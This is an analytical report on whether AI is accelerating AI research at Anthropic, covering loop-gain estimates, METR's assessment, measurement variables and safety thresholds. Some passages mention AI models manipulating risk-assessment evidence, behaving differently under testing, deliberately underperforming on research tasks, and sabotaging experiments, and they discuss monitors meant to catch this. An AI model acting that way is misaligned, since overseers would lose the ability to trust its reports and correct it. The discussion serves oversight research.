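Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength in September 2026. They set the returns to research at 1 in their three-factor formula for G. They estimated how capability responds to efficiency by comparing many models' ECI scores with their training compute. Each tripling of compute adds about 7 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their scale. They assumed that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

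With these values, G reaches 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent (nearer 17 per cent as a compound rate). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for G to reach 1, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point has raised productivity in practice, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card (the technical report) of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, which gives a G of about 0.56,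 well below the threshold.

The result depends heavily on each input. In every row below, the other inputs keep their original values.

| Change to the calculation | G |
|---|---|
| none | 0.56 |
| efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 0.21 |
| efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 1.18 |
| research effort grows 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold | 0.41 |
| the response of capability to efficiency is 5 instead of 6.5 | 0.43 |
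| AI makes staff twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff 12 times as productive | 1.01 |
| the fourfold gain applies only to labour, which has half the weight in research | 0.28 |

One published estimate, the tenfold figure for efficiency, is enough by itself to put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. They add that a gain in people's productivity raises research output by less, because labour is only one input. Their calculation also pairs a gain that staff reported for one model with another model's score.

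A second way to estimate how much research effort responds to capability gives a weaker feedback loop. It multiplies AI's share of research spending by γ, the value of capability relative to the number of AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues infer a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per ECI point from a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute against compute for running models, so one more point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running AI researchers took 20 per cent of the research budget, G would be between 0.2 and 0.4. For G to reach 1, that share would have to be 51 per cent at the top of the range for γ and more than 100 per cent at the bottom.

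However, the estimate of γ is old and combines two studies with different tasks and models. Nobody outside the companies knows AI's share of research spending. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding models rose 100-fold, but the share could have gone from 0.05 to 5 per cent or from 0.5 to 50. The rise shows that OpenAI found this use worth paying for, but not how much research resulted.

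### Why code is a poor measure of research

The most widely quoted figure from an AI company counts lines of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged (added to its shared software) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as a few years earlier. Anthropic cautions that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

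Kwa (2026) estimates from the extra code that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line is as useful and concise as before. Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute his assumptions. An increase of roughly this size could follow if, for example, coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else two thirds, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Eight times as much code would then double research output, even if nothing else improved. But if AI uses twice as many lines for the same function, the useful code would only have quadrupled and research output would rise by about 60 per cent.

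The share of code that AI writes is even less informative. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, but even a share that high could bring no gain in productivity if people spent as long checking the code as they used to spend writing it.

Some of Anthropic's internal tests come closer to research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, Anthropic gives each new model the same training code to speed up. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures are self-reported and unaudited, and they cover only problems that are easy to check.

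Judgement about what to try next is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. They also report that recent models did better on an optimisation problem than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on it, but still solved few complex debugging problems.

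### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

Productivity surveys target the right quantity, but respondents may not know the answer. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported gains of about four times with Mythos Preview and later gave much higher figures in informal polls.

Joel Becker and colleagues at METR had already shown how wrong such impressions can be. In a trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The AI systems in the trial are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but the gap between belief and measurement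 is still a reason to distrust surveys.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing could have influenced the answers. METR also cited its earlier research showing that people are badly calibrated when they answer such questions.

The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation, called serial labour acceleration, under which AI help would have to be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including at thinking, writing and meetings. The post describes a gain this large as very unlikely. Someone could truthfully report writing a program in a quarter of the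 time without being four times as productive overall.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR did the work at Anthropic's invitation from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it involved about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic give it free access to models.

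Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of internal models, and its analyses of how much AI speeds up research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

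The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of one of the company's system cards, reports that AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Like the public index, AECI uses a statistical model to place tests and AI systems on one scale, so not every system has to take every test. Anthropic then fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before and one after a chosen date, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The internal and public scores are not directly comparable because few results link the two scales.

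METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three unreleased models in its analysis, whose training runs finished between July and October.

Anthropic's own estimates had been rising. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before his article. The later card for Haiku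 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer unreleased models.

METR had also reviewed a private version of the August report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

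### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then on that estimate it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then have raised it from 1.2 to 2, or by about two thirds.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. People still run the research, mostly using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

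These conclusions don't establish a gain, G, above one. If feedback has already had its full effect, a two-thirds increase in pace corresponds to a G of 0.4, and G would be 0.5 even if AI caused the entire doubling. Both values are below the 0.56 in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, so their result and METR's are compatible. G could be higher if the full effect hasn't arrived yet.

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than two times. Progress comes from better algorithms and growing training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

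Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. If labour and experimental compute have equal weight, and only labour increases, tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. The next table applies this reasoning to different estimates of the overall speed-up, assuming that AI causes all of it.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour gain required |
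|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8-fold |
| 3 | 5 | 25-fold |

Cotra's own range is four- to ninefold at the start of the acceleration. She raises this to perhaps tenfold today, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner and AI has to help more and more to keep up the pace. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported an average gain of about 12-fold, which Cotra notes is close to her estimate.

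The agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. A 2.8-fold speedup in algorithmic progress requires a 4.7-fold labour gain if that weight is two thirds, and a 22-fold gain if it is one third.

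Even a tenfold labour gain would be compatible with a G below one. With equal weights, it raises research effort 3.2-fold. That is about 7 per cent for each of the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which gives a G of 0.47. The unreleased models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower G further.

The latest improvements could be worth more than this average. The 12-fold gain is twice what staff reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If labour has half the weight, that doubling would put the loop above the threshold only if the newer model scored less than about 2.3 points higher than Mythos 5. Even at 10 points a year, a company's models gain that much in under three months.

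### Objections to the doubling

One objection to the index is that its tasks all have answers that a program or another language model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may be slower. This matters more for claims about the whole economy than for claims about the feedback loop, since even faster progress on a narrow set of tasks could feed back into AI research.

The measured earlier pace may also be too low. METR's estimate of the speed-up is a ratio, so an error in the earlier pace matters as much as one in the current pace. If Anthropic's true slope before October 2025 was 20 per cent steeper than measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR considered this possibility and that members of its team disagreed about parts of the evidence.

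Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and that including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The first explanation would make the 1.9 estimate too high. The second would make scores harder to compare between companies, but would leave Anthropic's own acceleration largely intact.

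Growth in compute could also explain some of the acceleration. METR's published finding rules out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can also spend more on compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. That compute is part of the feedback if better models made it worth buying. If the company bought it because investors provided more money, some of the acceleration would last only as long as the money did. A breakdown of research compute would help separate these cases.

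People who look only at released models can reach a different conclusion. Mowshowitz accepts that the public scores could show a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after, but says the scores of the newer internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check that claim on the internal models themselves. Mowshowitz also notes that the result surprised some well-informed observers, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

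The most serious problem is that outsiders cannot check the main argument. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

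Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help other companies accelerate too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

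METR's judgement still carries some weight despite the redactions, because METR published findings that were unwelcome to Anthropic, including that the company had understated its acceleration in August. But the estimate of AI's contribution deserves less weight than the measured change in benchmark scores, because readers can examine some of the reasoning behind the scores and none of the reasoning behind the estimate.

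### Will the speed-up continue?

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration would keep compounding on its own only if G is above one, and a doubling so far doesn't establish that.

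Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share of research that an AI leads does not measure loop strength, because a company could automate more and more projects whose results hardly speed up the next model. Even complete automation would leave the loop close to the threshold if G then equals the returns to research and those returns are about 1.

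Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the missing quantity with a randomised trial of extra capability, instead of comparing AI with no AI. A company could give a new model to some research teams first, while the others kept the old one, and compare how much progress they made. If the models were one ECI point apart, the important question would be whether the gain was nearer 9 or 15 per cent.

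Such a small difference would be hard to detect. Suppose output varies between teams by about 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 9 per cent from 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 1,100 teams in each group. If the models were five points apart, about 45 teams in each group would be enough. The trial would have to measure useful research results rather than code, and run long enough for teams to learn how to use the new model. It would miss gains that pass from one team to another. But it would separate the effect of better AI from growth in staff and compute, which none of the published company figures do.

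## Could a measured variable be used to limit the process?

A trial of this kind would measure how strong a company's feedback loop is, but it wouldn't weaken the loop. Limiting recursive self-improvement also requires a threshold, a means of slowing development, and a response that is faster than the process.

### The cost of delay

Suppose capability doubles every four months and a company reports it three months late. By the time anyone can act on the report, capability is already about 1.7 times the reported level. If capability doubles every month instead, it is eight times the reported level. The last column of the table shows an accelerating process with a feedback exponent p of 1.5, whose first doubling also takes four months.

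| Delay before anyone acts | Doubles every four months | Doubles every month | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 4,096 times | 68 times |

To keep capability below 100 despite a three-month delay, an authority would have to act at about 60 in the first case and at 12.5 in the second. It therefore has to know the pace in advance to choose a safe margin, but recursive self-improvement may change that pace.

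Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for a risk report every three to six months, with information up to 30 days old at publication. Just before a new report appears, the public's latest information may be seven months old. If capability doubles every four months, it would have more than tripled in that time. Anthropic also commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research. This shortens the delay considerably, but only once the company has noticed the change. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had not always recognised large accelerations promptly and might miss them again.

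### What a usable variable needs

A usable variable has to cover the whole loop. If a rule limits only the compute for final training runs, a company can use more compute for experiments or for running automated researchers. The variable should also separate AI's contribution from growth in compute and staff. Hiring can also speed up progress, but that acceleration stops when the hiring does, whereas acceleration from a loop gain, G, above 1 sustains itself.

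The measurement has to arrive in time and be hard for both the company and its AI systems to game. Anthropic warns that AI may eventually do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that the company also told investors a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A model that deliberately did badly on research tasks would make the self-improvement loop look weaker than it is. Outsiders must also be able to check the result, since a company has a reason to report a low figure if a high one would force it to slow down.

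The ratings below are rough, and no candidate meets every requirement.

| Variable | Covers the whole loop | Isolates AI's contribution | Timely | Hard to game | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain, G | yes, if it includes spillovers and revenue | yes | no | partly | no |
| Generation time | speed only | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Research compute | no, one input | no | yes | mostly | mostly |
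| Measured speed-up | yes, as a total effect | no | no | partly | partly |
| Share of work automated | no, one link | partly | yes | no | partly |

The loop gain is the most informative of these, but measuring it well could take a trial with dozens or even hundreds of research teams, and the model in the trial might be obsolete before the results arrived. A measured speed-up is easier to obtain, though METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate one. A measured speed-up also combines every cause of faster progress.

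A company can quickly measure the share of its research that AI does, but it can also change the result by redefining the work. For example, it might count a project as human-led because a person approved the plan. Generation time has a similar problem because the company has to decide when a cycle begins and ends.

Research compute is the easiest variable to check, since large numbers of chips and their power supply are hard to hide. An authority can also restrict it directly. But the amount of research can still grow when compute is fixed, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

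### What companies could report

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research is automated, how fast AI improves, and how well people oversee the work. One is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which measures growth in algorithmic efficiency. Another is the share of research spending that goes to compute, which could rise as AI replaces staff. That share would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments, so it helps to know how the company divides its compute among activities. Because a single metric can be ambiguous in this way, Chan and colleagues expect the metrics to be most useful in combination.

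Many of their metrics concern oversight rather than speed. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company could record how often AI-written code has defects after different levels of human review. It could also run controlled tests in which it instructs an AI system to sabotage experiments, and count how often its monitoring catches the sabotage.

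Another kind of limit, based on these metrics, would let AI do research only as fast as people can check it. If AI produces 1,500 code changes a day and staff can properly review 1,000, the company would hold back the other 500, whatever the value of G. The rule would fail if reviewers began approving changes they didn't understand, so the company would also have to track the defects that reviewers missed.

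Some of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, for figures such as the distribution of compute and the number of times AI systems tried to subvert research. An industry total would capture gains that pass between laboratories, but it could hide one laboratory advancing faster than the rest.

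Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for the data they need to estimate G. These include the training compute of models released since 2024, total research spending, and the amounts spent on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They also ask what share of technical advances AI produces.

Spending figures would need a price index, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't. If a company's research spending quadruples in a year and average input prices fall by 20 per cent, research effort has grown fivefold. If efficiency triples in the same year, the returns to research, r, would be 0.68. Without the price correction, the estimate would be 0.79.

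None of these figures measures how long one cycle of self-improvement takes. Leading companies would provide that measurement if they reported their generation times, as Ord proposes.

Reporting a number still doesn't establish what anyone should do when it rises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Chan and colleagues give no cut-off for excessive automation. Anthropic has published figures on staff productivity and AI's role in development, but has not proposed levels at which they would trigger limits.

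### Caps, gates and waiting periods

Jafari and colleagues propose controlling the process directly with power caps, throttles on computing throughput, and evaluation gates, which are tests a system must pass before development continues. They present these as policies with provable guarantees against runaway growth, but the guarantees hold only if their model is right.

In that model, the speed of improvement is roughly a term for resources, such as compute and data, multiplied by terms that rise with capability. A power cap limits only the resources, so if p is above 1, it delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. The singularity is ruled out only if the terms that rise with capability satisfy Osgood's criterion at every future level of capability.

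An evaluation gate is meant to keep capability below a chosen level by stopping improvement before it gets there. This requires controls that can stop improvement completely and an accurate model of how those controls work. Jafari and colleagues also assume that capability changes continuously and that companies measure it on a fixed set of tests that they keep out of training. The companies have to know the lowest possible error on each test or choose a conservative value for it.

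Real models' scores can jump from one model to the next. If the limit is 160 on some index and the current model scores 155, the next could score 165 the first time anyone tests it. Testing during training would help, but a company would have to do it often enough to catch the model before it passed the limit. Jafari and colleagues leave discontinuities, random variation and interactions between several developers to future work, and all three matter for setting a limit in practice.

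Another option, which *Comprehension Audits* attributes to Lifland and colleagues, is a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. The wait would set a minimum generation time. If every route round the loop had to include it, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity. The wait would also slow the growth of a company's lead over its expected path. In Burtsev's model with a reproduction number of 1.5, a three-month wait would keep the doubling time of that lead above five months, however much the company spent.

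A waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on G, because an inspector could compare the date a model finished training with the date researchers began using it. But the rule would have to cover further training of existing models and changes to the software around them, or the fastest loops would bypass it. Companies could also respond by making each generation a larger improvement.

### Thresholds that companies have set

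Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations.

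It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic updated the policy again in August.

Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each triple in a year, their product grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress usually rises by less than its inputs.

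A loop with a G of 0.5 can also double the growth rate, so the threshold does not directly test whether G exceeds 1. The condition about further acceleration is meant to exclude this case, but it relies on a forecast. When Anthropic revised the threshold in July, it clarified that AI help doesn't count if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

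Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in late October 2026. In an amended filing on 2 November, it told investors that it might soon reach the threshold. It based this on internal measurements and expectations for the next generation of models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic had not found that any existing model crossed the threshold, though it was still evaluating the data. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

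A share-offering document is an imperfect source for a claim like this. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics may see the claim as promotion, since a company about to build self-improving AI sounds valuable. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the finance professor Jay Ritter says that companies also routinely fill such documents with possible risks. "May soon" is therefore better read as a warning than as a dated forecast.

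Reaching the threshold would not automatically slow Anthropic down. If the company withheld important parts of its risk report on such a model, it would have to give outside reviewers a nearly complete version and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. It also plans stronger security, comprehensive logs of AI development, and regular tests for dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic commits to delaying development in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, in which case it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

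Earlier, stricter versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic told investors that it was considering another revision, intended to keep people in control of frontier development.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a higher threshold with a stronger consequence. OpenAI reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it has a superhuman AI research scientist, or if AI produces a whole generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this for several months. It must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At five times the 2024 pace, three months spent confirming the speed-up would produce as much progress as 15 months did at the old rate. Anthropic can avoid that delay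 because its threshold also applies to a doubling it expects.

### Would such limits be worth having?

The case for a limit depends on what doesn't speed up along with AI research. Chan and colleagues point out that workers need time to retrain, and institutions need time to understand a technology and respond to it. Safety research may also lag, because progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capability. CBS News reports that Anthropic acknowledged new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Suppose the safety work on each generation takes six months, and the company can only do this work on one generation at a time. It has time to spare if a new generation arrives every year, but falls two months further behind with each generation if they arrive every four months.

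But a limit would also delay the benefits of AI, including some that make people safer. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that could forecast when and how someone might carry out a chemical or biological attack. If such forecasting is easier to automate than developing the weapons, faster research would bring the defence sooner relative to the threat, whereas a cap on the total pace would slow both.

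Another problem is rivals who ignore the limit. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one becomes less able to do safety research and influence the field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's share-offering document as treating recursive self-improvement as the core business plan and a slowdown as something only the whole industry can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI development to slow down.

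This argument suits a company with $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026), but it could still be right. If a rival's own loop gain is above 1, the acceleration will continue even if one company holds back. But if two laboratories exceed 1 only by building on each other's discoveries, either could bring the pair back below 1 by stopping.

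Regulators would also have to apply any threshold to noisy estimates. Suppose a rule slows every company whose measured speed-up is 2 or more, and the error is about as large as in METR's estimate, whose 95 per cent interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. The rule would wrongly slow a company with a true speed-up of 1.6 about 8 per cent of the time, and would miss one with a true speed-up of 2.5 about as often. If regulators waited until the whole interval lay above 2, they would not act until the measured speed-up reached about 2.7.

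The right threshold therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. A graded rule would reduce the harm from both, and Anthropic's policy allows for earlier thresholds with less demanding requirements. For example, a company might have to open its data to outside reviewers at a measured speed-up of 1.5, but halt larger training runs only at a much higher figure.
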